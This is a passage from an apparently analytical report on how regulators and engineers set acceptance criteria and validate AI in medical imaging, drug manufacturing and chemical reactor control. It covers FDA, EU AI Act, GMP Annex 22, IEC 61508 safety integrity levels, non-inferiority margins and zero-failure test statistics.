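The FDA has also begun to consider autonomy more directly, though only for generative AI, which produces text or other open-ended output. FDA (2026) announced a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI on 18 August. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes a risk scale with two axes. One runs from supplying information to acting fully autonomously, and the other measures the consequences of relying on a wrong output. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists prescribing a drug and starting a set of clinical orders as examples at the autonomous end.

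Nobody can test every question a user might ask such a device, so the FDA is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. The device would first pass benchmarks for clinical knowledge, safe behaviour and communication. The developer would then confirm its performance under clinical conditions. The evidence for this could range from old patient records, to a silent trial in which the outputs have no effect, to a randomised trial.

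The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before approval and rely more on monitoring afterwards. That could work for errors that are discovered within days, but it would work poorly for the imaging system. Suppose a hospital scans 400 patients a day, 2% of whom have cancer. If the system's true sensitivity is 80% instead of the expected 90%, it will miss an extra 0.8 cancers a day. If missed cancers take nine months to surface, the hospital will have sent home about 220 additional patients with cancer before the first of them returns.

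None of this is policy yet. FDA says its *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is neither draft nor final guidance and does not set out what evidence the agency will expect. The comment period closed on 19 October 2026. RAPS's *GenAI* counted more than 500 comments, which gave widely differing advice. The paper would not cover the imaging system anyway, because that system sorts scans into two groups and does not generate content.

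### Medical devices and the AI Act in the European Union

The EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation puts medical devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment belongs at least in class IIa. It moves to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. A missed cancer can be fatal, so the imaging system belongs at least in class IIb and arguably in class III.

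In the EU, a device manufacturer usually hires a *notified body*, an organisation designated by a member state to assess devices, rather than applying to a central agency for approval. The notified body examines the technical file, the quality system and the clinical evaluation. The clinical evaluation must support the intended purpose that the manufacturer claims. If the claim is that the software can discharge patients by itself, evidence from radiologists who used it as an aid is unlikely to be enough. The regulation does not require a doctor to review each output.

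The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for *high-risk* systems. These include AI used in certain listed fields, and AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, that needs third-party assessment under listed EU product laws. The developer must manage risks throughout the system's life and train and test it on relevant, sufficiently representative data. The developer must also keep technical records, make the system log events, design it for human oversight, and achieve and declare an appropriate level of accuracy. The Act leaves developers and standards bodies to decide what level is appropriate.

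The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 2026, postponed these duties to December 2027 for the listed fields and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Lawmakers have also argued over how far the Act should apply to products that already have their own safety laws, so a developer should check the amended text before planning around either date. Device law still applies during the delay, and it already requires evidence that the imaging system is safe.

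### Whether "human oversight" rules out unsupervised decisions

Article 14 of the AI Act requires a developer to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand the system's limits, notice faults, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the system's risk, context of use and level of autonomy.

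Article 14 does not require a person to approve each decision. Its wording concerns what people are able to do, and its reference to levels of autonomy makes sense only if some systems act by themselves. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, the same article adds that two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers would have had little need to add that rule if the article already required a person to check every decision.

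Article 14 rules out a system that nobody can correct. A hospital that sends discharge letters within seconds and never reviews them would struggle to show that anyone can reverse a decision in time. It would have a much better case if it held the letters for a day, audited a sample and gave a named doctor the power to suspend the software. At the reactor, a stop button gives little oversight if a fault becomes irreversible before the operator understands it. Results from seeded-error tests and timed drills can therefore help show compliance with Article 14.

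Data protection law may be the greater obstacle for the hospital. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing further care to someone with a suspected cancer probably has such an effect. The exceptions are narrow, especially for decisions based on health data, which require explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A hospital could satisfy Article 14 of the AI Act and still need that consent or such a law before it discharged anyone automatically.

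### Self-evolving safety components in machinery

The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from January 2027. It requires a third party, not just the manufacturer, to assess safety components that use machine learning with fully or partially *self-evolving* behaviour to perform a safety function. The same requirement applies to such systems when they are built into machinery. Autonomous machinery may not act beyond its defined task and movement space, its safety software must record data on safety-related decisions, and people must be able to correct it at any time.

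The term "self-evolving" clearly covers a controller that adjusts its own parameters every night. It is open to dispute whether it also covers a model that engineers train once and then freeze, because training shaped the model's behaviour but the model does not change by itself. A manufacturer that treats a frozen model as not self-evolving saves the cost of an outside assessment but risks having to withdraw the product if the authorities disagree.

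In a chemical plant, the regulation applies to machinery with moving parts, such as the reactor's stirrer and pumps, while other laws cover the pressure vessel and the site as a whole. Software that only adjusts the flow of cooling water in normal operation may not count as a safety component.

### Medicines manufacturing and the dispute over generative AI

*Annex 22* would add AI to the EU's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for drug factories. The EU and PIC/S jointly published the draft in July 2025 and took comments until October, according to NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025). The draft covers critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Models in these applications must be *static*, meaning they do not keep learning during use, and *deterministic*, meaning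 the same input always gives the same output. The draft excludes generative AI from critical applications, and where it is used in non-critical ones, a qualified person must make sure its outputs are suitable.

Under the PIC/S draft, a factory may let a permitted model act alone if it carries out the full tests. If an operator makes the final decision, the factory may test the model less, but it must then monitor the operator's performance as it would for any other manual task, and in critical processes it may have to check every output. Testing less is reasonable only if the operator catches the model's errors, and the experiments on automation bias give reason to doubt that.

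The draft sets rules for pass marks and test data. It also calls for a record of which features in the test data led to each decision, and a review of whether those features make sense. For example, a model might reject cracked vials correctly in testing, but a heat map might show that it responds to a reflection that happened to appear beside the cracks. Moving the lamp would then move the reflection and cause the model to fail.

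The case for excluding models that keep learning is strong, because test results become less relevant each time the model changes. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from two international standards organisations, makes the same argument about safety systems whose behaviour drifts away from what engineers tested. Determinism also helps because, if a factory releases a bad batch, investigators can give the model the same data and see the same mistake. According to Digital Journal, the draft is meant to prevent unsafe use of adaptive or opaque models.

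Generative AI can make up a laboratory result that looks as plausible as a real one, and a supplier may change a cloud-based model without telling the factory. Some errors in drug manufacturing are also hard to detect and can reach many patients.

Critics of the line can reply that a deterministic model may be consistently wrong. A model whose output varies slightly but errs once in 10,000 decisions is safer than a deterministic one that errs once in 100, and a factory can measure both rates. Engineers can also freeze a language model and, with enough control over the software and hardware, make it return the same output for the same input. The draft presents its exclusion of generative AI as a consequence of its determinism rule, so it does not explain why a language model made deterministic in this way should remain excluded.

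Responses to the 2025 consultation suggested support for allowing generative AI, which led the European Medicines Agency (EMA) to reconsider. The EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* describes a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, where outside experts presented evidence on the first day and the drafting group reviewed it privately on the second. Much of the discussion concerned *guardrails*, checks that block or flag bad output. The EMA asked how reliably guardrails catch made-up data, whether they keep working when the underlying model changes, and what proof of this a factory should provide. It also asked whether some critical decisions would be unsafe under any combination of guardrails and human oversight.

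A guardrail that sounds reliable can still let through too many errors. Suppose a language model copies 10,000 test results into batch records and invents one in every 200. A guardrail that catches 95% of the 50 invented results would miss two or three, any of which could lead to the release of a contaminated batch. Conventional software could copy the same results without inventing any. The factory would therefore need to show both the guardrail's catch rate and a benefit that a simpler method could not provide. Judging a frozen generative model on this evidence seems better than a blanket exclusion. Nobody has yet offered a comparable way to keep the evidence up to date for a model that learns during use.

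The dispute was still unresolved in the latest published accounts. In February, EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments and expected to publish the final text by the end of the year. Scilife, which sells quality-management software, notes that the workshop did not amend the draft, and IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) listed the annex as unadopted on 5 August. A factory that plans to use a generative model for critical work is therefore relying on a change that the EMA has discussed but not made.

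### Functional safety in industrial plants

Chemical plants rely heavily on *IEC 61508*, an international standard for electronic and programmable safety systems. It deals with *functional safety*, the part of safety that depends on such systems working correctly. Engineers identify the hazards, decide how far each safety function must reduce the risk, and assign that function a safety integrity level. They then have to control both random failures, which happen when hardware wears out or breaks, and systematic failures, which come from mistakes in design or specification and recur whenever the same conditions arise.

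Errors in a trained model are mostly systematic. The standard's methods for preventing these errors rely on a written specification, which a trained model lacks. ISO/IEC acknowledges that established functional safety standards do not yet cover AI, and that some explicitly forbid its use.

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 grades possible uses of AI by *usage level*, which depends on how the AI affects a safety function. The reactor examples in the table are invented.

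| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the reactor |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make automated decisions | Decides when to trip the reactor |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system but makes no automated decisions | Looks for faults in the trip's thermometers |
| B1 | Helps only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | Helps engineers design the trip logic |
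| B2 | Helps only in development, for a function that makes no automated decisions | Helps engineers design a fault display |
| C | Has no part in a safety function but can affect one indirectly | Controls the cooling while a separate trip stands by |
| D | Has no part in a safety function and cannot affect one | Forecasts the yield on an isolated computer |

The report also sorts the technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and review class I technology using existing functional safety standards. Class II technology does not fully fit those standards, but engineers can identify additional methods that give it the necessary properties. No such methods are known for class III. A small model with a few understandable rules might be class I, while a large neural network that reads camera images is class II at best. Class and usage level together give a rough indication of risk, so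 the same network might be acceptable at level D and unacceptable at A1.

Changing a plant's design can therefore reduce the evidence required. An AI controller that also decides when to trip the reactor is at level A1, but it moves to level C if an independent conventional trip does that instead. ISO/IEC's example of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a plant's safety system has to act.

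Level C still needs evidence, because the AI can make an accident more likely without changing the trip. Suppose the trip fails once in every 100 times the reactor needs it. With the old controller, the temperature reached the trip point once in ten years, so the plant could expect one unprotected runaway in 1,000 years. If the AI lets the temperature reach that point once a year, the plant could expect one in 100 years. If the plant relies on the AI to keep such events rare, an assessor could fairly argue that the AI has become part of the safety arrangements and needs stricter proof.

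TR 5469 contains information but no requirements, so no plant can comply with it. A more demanding series, TS 22440, is in preparation. BSI, the British standards body, says a joint group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it. Part 3 of the series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, covers examples of application. It was a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026. A committee draft can still change substantially, so it would be a weak basis for a contract or a safety case.

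### Nuclear regulation in the United Kingdom

British nuclear regulation sets the outcomes that operators must achieve but does not prescribe a test, so each operator chooses how to justify its system. After a 2026 project with industry, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) concluded that this approach suits AI, because the safety of an application depends on how its designers build and use it. The project covered two uses of AI, both for interpreting images or video. ONR says its findings are not a formal regulatory position, and a separate team will judge any real proposal.

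Under an outcome-based rule, an operator cannot know in advance how much evidence will satisfy the assessors, so it may test too little and be refused, or test far more than it needs to. But a fixed test designed for today's image classifiers might be useless for a controller, and developers would be tempted to build systems to pass it. While the methods are still changing, an outcome-based rule is probably better, provided that operators and inspectors agree on the kind of evidence before anyone starts to collect it.

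### Where the rules leave gaps

The FDA reviews the imaging system before sale in the United States, and a notified body does so in the EU. Both examine the product and the manufacturer's claims about it, but they don't check whether a particular hospital has unusual patients, an old scanner or nobody to read the scans that the system declines. The hospital has to collect that evidence itself.

A more serious gap opens if a hospital buys software cleared as an aid for radiologists and stops having radiologists check the results. The FDA mainly regulates what manufacturers make and claim, and generally not how doctors practise. The hospital could therefore use the software on patients in a way for which no regulator has seen evidence, restrained only by liability law, professional rules and state law. States can also relax their own rules, as Utah did with a temporary exemption that let an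 AI system renew prescriptions. EU law closes more of this gap, because anyone who changes the intended purpose of a device already on the market takes on the manufacturer's obligations.

The reactor controller may not need product approval. The AI Act's list of critical infrastructure includes water, gas, heating and electricity supply but not chemical production, so the controller counts as high-risk only if it is a safety component of a product that needs third-party assessment. The Machinery Regulation may not cover it either. If the reactor makes a drug ingredient, Annex 22 could apply once it is final, but it is meant to protect patients, and a runaway reaction that kills two operators could leave every finished batch within specification. Major-accident laws require large chemical sites to show that they control their hazards, but set no test for a trained model. In Britain, the Health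 and Safety Executive, which took part in ONR's project, helps to enforce these laws.

A plant that classes its AI as ordinary process control can thus receive the least outside scrutiny, even though the AI's performance determines how often the last safeguards have to work. The plant's own engineers then have to set an acceptable level of risk and record the figure before they see any test results.

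## Setting the pass mark before testing

An acceptance criterion is the pass mark for a test, and it gives little protection unless someone fixes it before the test begins. Suppose a hospital hopes its imaging system will reach a sensitivity of 90% but doesn't write that down. It tests the system on 100 cancers, and the system passes 86 of them to a doctor. The project team has spent two years on the system, so one member suggests that 85% was always the realistic target. Another notices that six of the 14 missed cancers were on blurred scans. Without those six, the score is 86 out of 94, or 91%. Either argument might be sound, but the team wouldn't have made it if the system had scored 92%. Nor has anyone looked for blurred scans among the cancers that the system caught.

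The PIC/S draft of Annex 22 tries to prevent this. A process expert is responsible for the criteria, and the factory approves them before acceptance testing starts. The test plan must also state how to calculate each measure, which stops the team from switching to a more favourable one. The factory has to document, investigate and "fully justify" any failed criterion or omitted test data. That wording is rather lenient, because it lets a factory explain a failure away. A stricter rule would let the team correct a wrong criterion, but only openly, with a new approval and a new test on fresh data.

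Developers should not set the pass mark alone. The National Academies describe how designers choose an accuracy target by weighing the cost of collecting more data against the error rate and the cost of handling errors elsewhere in the system. This is sensible, but the target then depends partly on what the developer can afford. The National Academies want a separate team to handle verification and validation. They also suggest that several teams write requirements independently, since agreement between them is a good sign. A hospital could ask two groups of doctors to propose pass marks without seeing the developer's forecasts.

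The pass mark also has to be achievable. Adelard warns that an AI component will fail any absolute requirement, such as "detects every cancer". The mark needs to specify a number and the range of inputs it applies to.

### Three ways to choose the number

Clause 4.3 of draft Annex 22 ("No decrease") requires the criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process the model replaces. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November 2026, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The rule is easy to defend to patients, and it spares the hospital from deciding how many missed cancers are acceptable in principle. But it provides no baseline when the AI does something nobody did before, and it can keep a poor standard in place.

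The hospital also has to identify correctly which process it is replacing. A system that misses 10% of cancers looks like an improvement if doctors now read scans alone and miss 15%. But if doctors already use the software as decision support and miss only 2%, the same system acting alone would miss five times as many. If scans wait two months for a reader, the harm from that delay is also part of the present process.

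The comparison has to cover the whole process, including the cancers that doctors dismiss after the system has passed them on. If the system clears 10% of cancers and doctors dismiss 3% of the rest, the new process misses 12.7%, which is better than the 15% that doctors miss on their own. If they dismiss 10% of the rest, it misses 19%, which is worse. A hospital that compared only the system's 10% with the doctors' 15% would approve the new process in both cases.

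Another approach is to set an absolute tolerable rate of harm. A company might decide that it can accept one runaway reaction in 5,000 years, and its engineers then work out how reliable each safeguard has to be. This suits the reactor because no plant has enough runaways to compare one controller with another. But someone has to justify the number, and a controller can meet it while being less safe than the one it replaces.

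The British nuclear standard, *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), requires operators to keep reducing a risk until the cost and effort of the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the safety gained. Adelard shows why a tolerable rate alone does not meet this standard. If a plant limits the AI's output to a range in which every value is safe, the risk is tolerable, but a random number generator would be just as safe. The operator still has to show that the AI is preferable to a conventional component. Adelard thinks an AI system with a marginal benefit on some inputs is unlikely to meet the standard, particularly if it adds new hazards, and doubts that AI will outperform an existing solution on every input.

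Under ALARP, an operator must consider alternatives that the other methods leave out, such as hiring a second radiologist. But ALARP provides no figure in advance, so a developer cannot know when it has done enough. The three methods work best together. The tolerable rate limits harm, the no-decrease rule excludes any system less safe than the current one even if it meets that limit, and ALARP is used to choose between designs that satisfy both.

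### Safety integrity levels

For a safety function in a plant, IEC 61508 turns the tolerable rate into a band. The measure depends on how often the function has to act. For a trip that rarely acts, it is the *probability of failure on demand*, the chance that the trip does not work when needed, and for a function that acts often or continuously, it is the rate of dangerous failures per hour. The equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs puts the dividing line at one demand a year. The bands below appear in The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), which covers failure on demand, and in a poster from the instrument maker PR electronics, which covers both measures.

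| SIL | Probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour | The hourly rate as an average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 114 years |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?* calculates the required probability of failure for a function that acts rarely by dividing the tolerable rate of the hazard by the rate of demands. If the company accepts one runaway in 5,000 years and the temperature reaches the trip point once in ten years, the trip may fail on at most 0.0002 ÷ 0.1 = 0.002 of demands, which is in SIL 2. If a new AI controller lets the temperature reach that point once a year, the limit falls to 0.0002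 and the plant needs a SIL 3 trip. Without a trip, the AI may cause at most one dangerous failure in 5,000 years, or about 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, so the trained model itself would have to meet SIL 3.

Before testing, the plant should fix the assumptions behind the calculation as well as the band. The 61508 Association works through the example of a pressure safeguard with three sensors and two valves. Its first calculation shows risk reduced by a factor of 777. Allowing for more shared faults and for annual tests that miss some defects lowers the factor to 295. Both results are in SIL 2, but a plant that needed a factor of 500 would pass under the first assumptions and fail under the second. The calculation also covers only random hardware failures, so it cannot show that a trained model is safe, because the model's errors are mostly systematic.

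### Fixed goals and non-inferiority

In a clinical test, the hospital can require the system to beat a fixed goal. If the goal is a sensitivity of 85%, the whole 95% confidence interval has to lie above 85%. A system that catches 880 of 1,000 cancers scores 88%, with an interval of roughly 86% to 90%, and passes. This design needs no comparison group, but the result depends heavily on the test cases, because scans with mostly large tumours would make 85% easy to reach.

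The alternative is to compare the new process with clinicians on the same patients, so that easy cases raise both scores. No finite test can prove that two processes perform exactly equally, so researchers choose a *non-inferiority margin*, the largest deficit they will accept. The new process passes if the confidence interval for the difference in performance rules out a larger deficit.

A loose margin can let a worse system pass. Suppose that doctors alone, the present process, find 1,700 of 2,000 cancers (85%) and the new process finds 1,640 (82%). The doctors find 180 cancers that the new process misses, and it finds 120 that they miss. The difference is three percentage points in the doctors' favour, with a confidence interval from about 1.3 to 4.7 points. The new process would fail with a margin of one point but pass with a margin of five, even though the same data show convincingly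 that it is worse. In a region with 2,000 such cancers a year, it would miss about 60 more than the doctors do.

The hospital can choose a margin by working out how many extra missed cancers it would allow. A margin of five points would allow up to 100 a year in that region, and the hospital should be able to name a benefit to patients that is worth that many. A shorter wait for treatment might justify a small margin. Saving on salaries is a much weaker reason, because the patients who bear the risk may receive none of the money.

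The criterion must also state what the margin is a percentage of. The MASAI trial, for example, allowed up to 20% more interval cancers. For a process with a sensitivity of 85%, "20% worse" could mean missing 18% of cancers instead of 15%, or catching 68% instead of 85%. Each new version should also be tested against the original comparator. If each is instead compared with the version before it, with a margin of three percentage points, four successive versions could each lose two points of sensitivity and still pass, for a total loss of eight points.

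Clause 4.3 of the draft annex appears to allow no margin, since the criterion must not be lower than present performance. A drug factory would then need a model that exceeds present performance to prove compliance with confidence.

### Weighing errors by their consequences

Changing how suspicious a scan must look before an imaging system sends it to a doctor usually trades missed cancers for unnecessary referrals, or the reverse. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, a cautious setting with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity misses two of the 20 cancers and refers 196 healthy people. A less cautious setting with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity misses four cancers and refers 98 healthy people. The less cautious setting has higher accuracy, 89.8% against 80.2%, although it misses twice as many cancers.

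To choose between them, the hospital has to decide roughly how many needless referrals are as bad as one missed cancer. The looser setting avoids 98 needless referrals but misses two more cancers, so the cautious one is better if a missed cancer is worse than 49 needless referrals. Most doctors and patients would probably say it is, though they might hesitate if each referral led to a biopsy, which carries its own risks.

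In a plant, the corresponding errors are a missed trip and a spurious one. IEC 61508, as quoted in Schneider Electric's *Functional Safety Terminology*, classes spurious operation of a safety function as a "safe failure". The name is slightly misleading, because a needless shutdown forces a restart, when conditions change quickly, and operators who see many false alarms start to ignore them. Adelard notes that extra spurious trips may cancel the benefit of introducing the AI. The plant should therefore set a separate limit for each error and make the limit for missed trips far stricter.

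### Subgroups and abstention

A system can have a high average sensitivity and still perform dangerously badly on a small group of cases. If it catches 92% of 900 cancers scanned on new machines and 60% of 100 scanned on an old one, its overall sensitivity is 88.8%. It would pass a mark of 85%, but a hospital with only the old machine would miss four cancers in ten. Training tends to produce this pattern because learning algorithms usually minimise average error. The National Academies conclude that current machine learning components fall short of safety-critical standards partly for this reason, and they want lower error rates in scenarios where errors do more harm.

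Pharmaceutical Online gives an example from a consultant to a drug company that used an AI tool to rate the risk of manufacturing faults. The tool had learned from a site that made sterile products. It relied on words such as "sterile", which were missing from the records at a packaging site, so it rated every fault there low or medium, although some deserved a high rating. Staff approved each rating because it looked plausible. The pattern emerged only when the consultant's team compared several months of results by site. Testing the tool against a criterion for each site, such as "rates at least 95% of high-risk faults as high", would have exposed the problem before the packaging site started using it.

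The PIC/S draft allows different criteria for different subgroups, but each added criterion gives a good system another chance to fail through bad luck. If it has a 5% chance of failing each of ten independent checks this way, it has about a 40% chance of failing at least one. The hospital should therefore keep the list short, include the groups that its hazard analysis singles out, and exclude from the intended use any group with too few cases to test.

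Abstentions need a separate limit because a system can raise its score by declining hard cases. Suppose a system wrongly clears 100 of 1,000 cancers. If it abstains on the 200 hardest and wrongly clears 20 of the other 800, its sensitivity on the scans it decides rises from 90% to 97.5%. That may be a real improvement, but the 200 hard cancers then depend on doctors who may miss many of them. The hospital should score the whole process, including the cases the system declines, and cap the abstention rate at what its staff can handle.

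### Whether "as good as a human" is enough

Few hospitals or plants know how well their staff perform. Clause 4.3 implies that the factory knows how well the process it is replacing performs, and Pharmaceutical Online points out that this means measuring the people who do the job today. If a hospital counts only the missed cancers that led to complaints, it will overrate its doctors and set the pass mark too high. Testing them on unusually hard scans in a laboratory will underrate them and make the mark too low. An average also hides differences between doctors. If individual doctors catch between 75% and 92% of cancers, a system that catches 85% would miss more cancers among the best doctors' patients than those doctors do.

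Two systems with the same error rate can cause different amounts of harm, even if the rate is measured perfectly. If doctors miss 15% of cancers and each reading is independent, two rounds of screening miss 2.25%. Software that misses 10% and repeats the same mistakes the next year still misses 10%. Real results fall between these extremes, because a faint tumour is hard for every doctor to spot and a growing one becomes easier for the software. Identical copies of the software at different sites also make the same mistakes. Training each copy slightly differently might help, but Adelard considers the effect unpredictable. Each version would also need its own tests, and flaws in the shared data would remain.

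The software would also make some errors that no doctor would. Adelard describes how a model might learn to recognise the name of the hospital on an image instead of the disease, if most of the positive examples came from one place. Such a model could mark a scan from another hospital as healthy despite a large, obvious tumour. It might make the same number of errors as the doctors, yet the cancers it missed could be bigger and more urgent, and colleagues who know what a tired radiologist tends to overlook would not think to check for them.

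Supporters of early adoption reply that demanding perfection leads to avoidable deaths when the present process is poor, and the earlier arithmetic on delayed approval supports them. If the new process misses 12.7% of cancers instead of 15%, a region with 2,000 cancers a year that waits three years for a better version will miss 138 more cancers. This is a good argument, but only if the hospital has measured how poor the present process is and has no cheaper way to improve it. The argument is much weaker for a reactor whose safeguards already make a runaway very rare, because a new controller can save few lives there and could cause several deaths.

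"As good as a human" is therefore a reasonable minimum standard for the total number of errors, but the pass mark also needs limits on obvious errors, errors in the worst-performing subgroup, and errors that many sites would share.

### Criteria for the two examples

The figures below are invented, and a real operator would replace them with its own measurements. The system must meet the requirement in every row. Where a row gives an accuracy percentage, the whole 95% confidence interval must fall on the passing side of that figure.

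The imaging system replaces doctors who read scans alone and miss 15% of cancers. The non-inferiority margin is zero, so the system may not miss a larger share than the doctors do. There is no allowance for worse performance because doctors are available and patients would gain nothing else from the change.

| Imaging system | Pass mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed by the whole new process | Fewer than doctors miss on the same scans, with a confidence interval that excludes zero difference | No decrease |
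| Cancers that the software clears | Below 12% | An upper limit that holds even if the doctors do badly |
| Cancers that all three doctors on a panel found | Software clears fewer than 1% | Errors that no human would make |
| Healthy patients discharged | Above 75% | Needless referrals use up doctors' time |
| Each hospital, scanner model, age band and patients with implants | Software clears fewer than 15% of cancers, or the group leaves the intended use | Weaknesses hidden by the average |
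| Abstentions | At most 5% overall and 10% in any group | Staff can read 20 extra scans a day |
| Unreadable or out-of-scope scans | Software refuses more than 99% | No doctor will notice them |

The reactor controller adjusts cooling and feed within a fixed band, with a separate conventional trip as a backup. The company accepts one runaway in 5,000 years.

| Reactor controller | Pass mark | Reason |
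|---|---|---|
| Temperature reaches the trip point | At most once in ten years, and no more often than with the present controller | Keeps the required trip within SIL 2 |
| Independent trip | Fails on at most 0.002 of demands, with no credit for the AI | Meets the tolerable rate |
| Commands outside the fixed band | None reaches the valves, because conventional hardware blocks them | The model's own limits are hard to prove |
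| Frozen, drifting or lost sensor signals, and pump failure | Hands over or reaches a safe state before the temperature leaves its normal range, in every listed test | A runaway can follow within four minutes |
| Start-up, shutdown, hottest permitted feed and a scaled cooling jacket | Temperature stays within five degrees of target in each | Rare conditions hidden by the average |
| Needless shutdowns | At most one a year, and no more than at present | Restarts add risk |
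| Abstentions | At most one a month, and the fallback regains control from every state in which one occurs in testing | Handovers tend to come at bad moments |

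## Why validation can take more work than development

A developer with a good collection of labelled scans can train a new version of the imaging system in a few weeks. Testing it against the pass marks may take much longer. To meet one of those marks, the software must clear fewer than 1% of the cancers that all three doctors on a panel found. To show this, the hospital needs at least 299 such cancers, and the software has to refer every one of them to a doctor. If 2% of patients have cancer and all three doctors find half of those cancers, the hospital must collect scans from about 30,000 patients, which takes 75 days at 400 scans a day. If the software fails and the developer retrains it, the hospital needs a fresh set of scans.

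### Where the extra work comes from

A trained model has no complete specification, so a tester cannot look up the right output for each input. Adelard points out that tasks that need human judgement may have no single correct answer. For example, two good doctors could disagree about whether a faint shadow on a medical image deserves a second look.

With conventional software, engineers can catch many errors in the design and the code before they test the finished program. The National Academies note that an error costs far more to fix if engineers find it late than if they find it while analysing the requirements. A trained model offers few chances to catch errors early, because its behaviour comes from thousands or millions of numerical weights set during training, and no design decision determines a particular answer. Engineers find most errors only when they test the finished model.

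Engineers also learn less from each test of software than from a test of a physical structure. A mechanical engineer who has loaded a beam with 10 tonnes and then 20 knows roughly what 15 will do, because the beam bends smoothly as the load grows. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that software lacks this continuity. It fails on particular combinations of events, and engineers usually cannot identify a stress that makes failure steadily more likely. Trained models have the same problem, since a model may read two similar scans correctly and misread one that lies between them. The number of possible scans of 512 by 512 pixels with 4,096 shades of grey has about 947,000 digits. Most of those scans would be noise, but there are still far too many realistic ones to test.

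Dangerous cases are also rare. A month of reactor data may contain 700 hours of steady running and no pump failures. If 1% of the hospital's patients have metal implants and 2% of those have cancer, the hospital would need to scan about 1.5 million patients, or ten years' worth, to find 299 cancers in patients with implants.

Finally, any retraining can change the model's behaviour on every input. Suppose the developer adds 500 scans of patients with implants because the system keeps missing their tumours. The new version may find those tumours but start to miss small ones in other patients. When engineers change conventional software, they usually test the changed part and rerun a limited set of older tests. Adelard says that when they change an AI system, they must repeat all the testing and usually the whole training process.

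### The zero-failure bound

The figure of 299 comes from a short calculation. Call each occasion on which the system has to act a *demand*, and let *p* be the probability that it fails on any one of them. The chance that it handles *n* independent demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a clean run would be very unlikely at some failure rate, a clean run is good evidence that the true rate is lower. Testers commonly treat 5% as unlikely enough, so they solve

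(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *p*). For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so *n* ≈ 3/*p*. A tester who wants 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 demands needs about 300 demands without a failure (299 by the exact formula).

If the system fails once, the tester can still reach the same confidence with a longer test. The chance of seeing at most one failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹, and setting that to 0.05 gives *n* ≈ 4.74/*p*.

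| Claim, at 95% confidence | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 100 demands | 299 demands | 473 | 628 |
| Fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands | 2,995 demands | 4,742 | 6,294 |
| Fails less than 10⁻⁷ times per hour | 30 million hours | 47 million | 63 million |

The last row shows the boundary between SIL 2 and SIL 3 for a function that acts continuously. Running one unit for thirty million hours would take about 3,400 years. A company running 1,000 identical units could finish in three and a half years, provided that none failed and nobody changed the software.

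Before testing starts, the tester has to choose how many failures to allow. Suppose the team plans to stop after 299 demands without a failure, but sees one failure and decides to continue to 473 demands, passing the system if there is no second failure. A system with a true failure rate of 1 in 100 demands then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

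The test can also reject good systems. A system that fails once in 200 demands has half the maximum allowed failure rate of 1 in 100, yet it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 demands without a failure. To pass 95% of the time, its failure rate would have to be about 1/58 of the limit. A developer who cannot promise that much should plan a longer test that allows some failures.

The reactor's independent trip may fail on at most 0.002 of demands, and showing that it meets this limit takes 1,497 demands without a failure. The temperature reaches the trip point only once in ten years, so waiting for real demands would take about 15,000 years. Engineers can instead feed the trip an artificial signal and, at ten tests an hour, finish in about a week. If the plant had no trip and relied on the AI controller to keep runaways below one in 5,000 years, testing the controller would also take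 about 15,000 years of operation without a runaway. Artificial signals could not shorten that test, because the controller's safety depends on how it responds to the reactor from minute to minute. A simulator could shorten it, but engineers would then have to show that the simulator behaves like the reactor.

### Why the demands must be independent and representative

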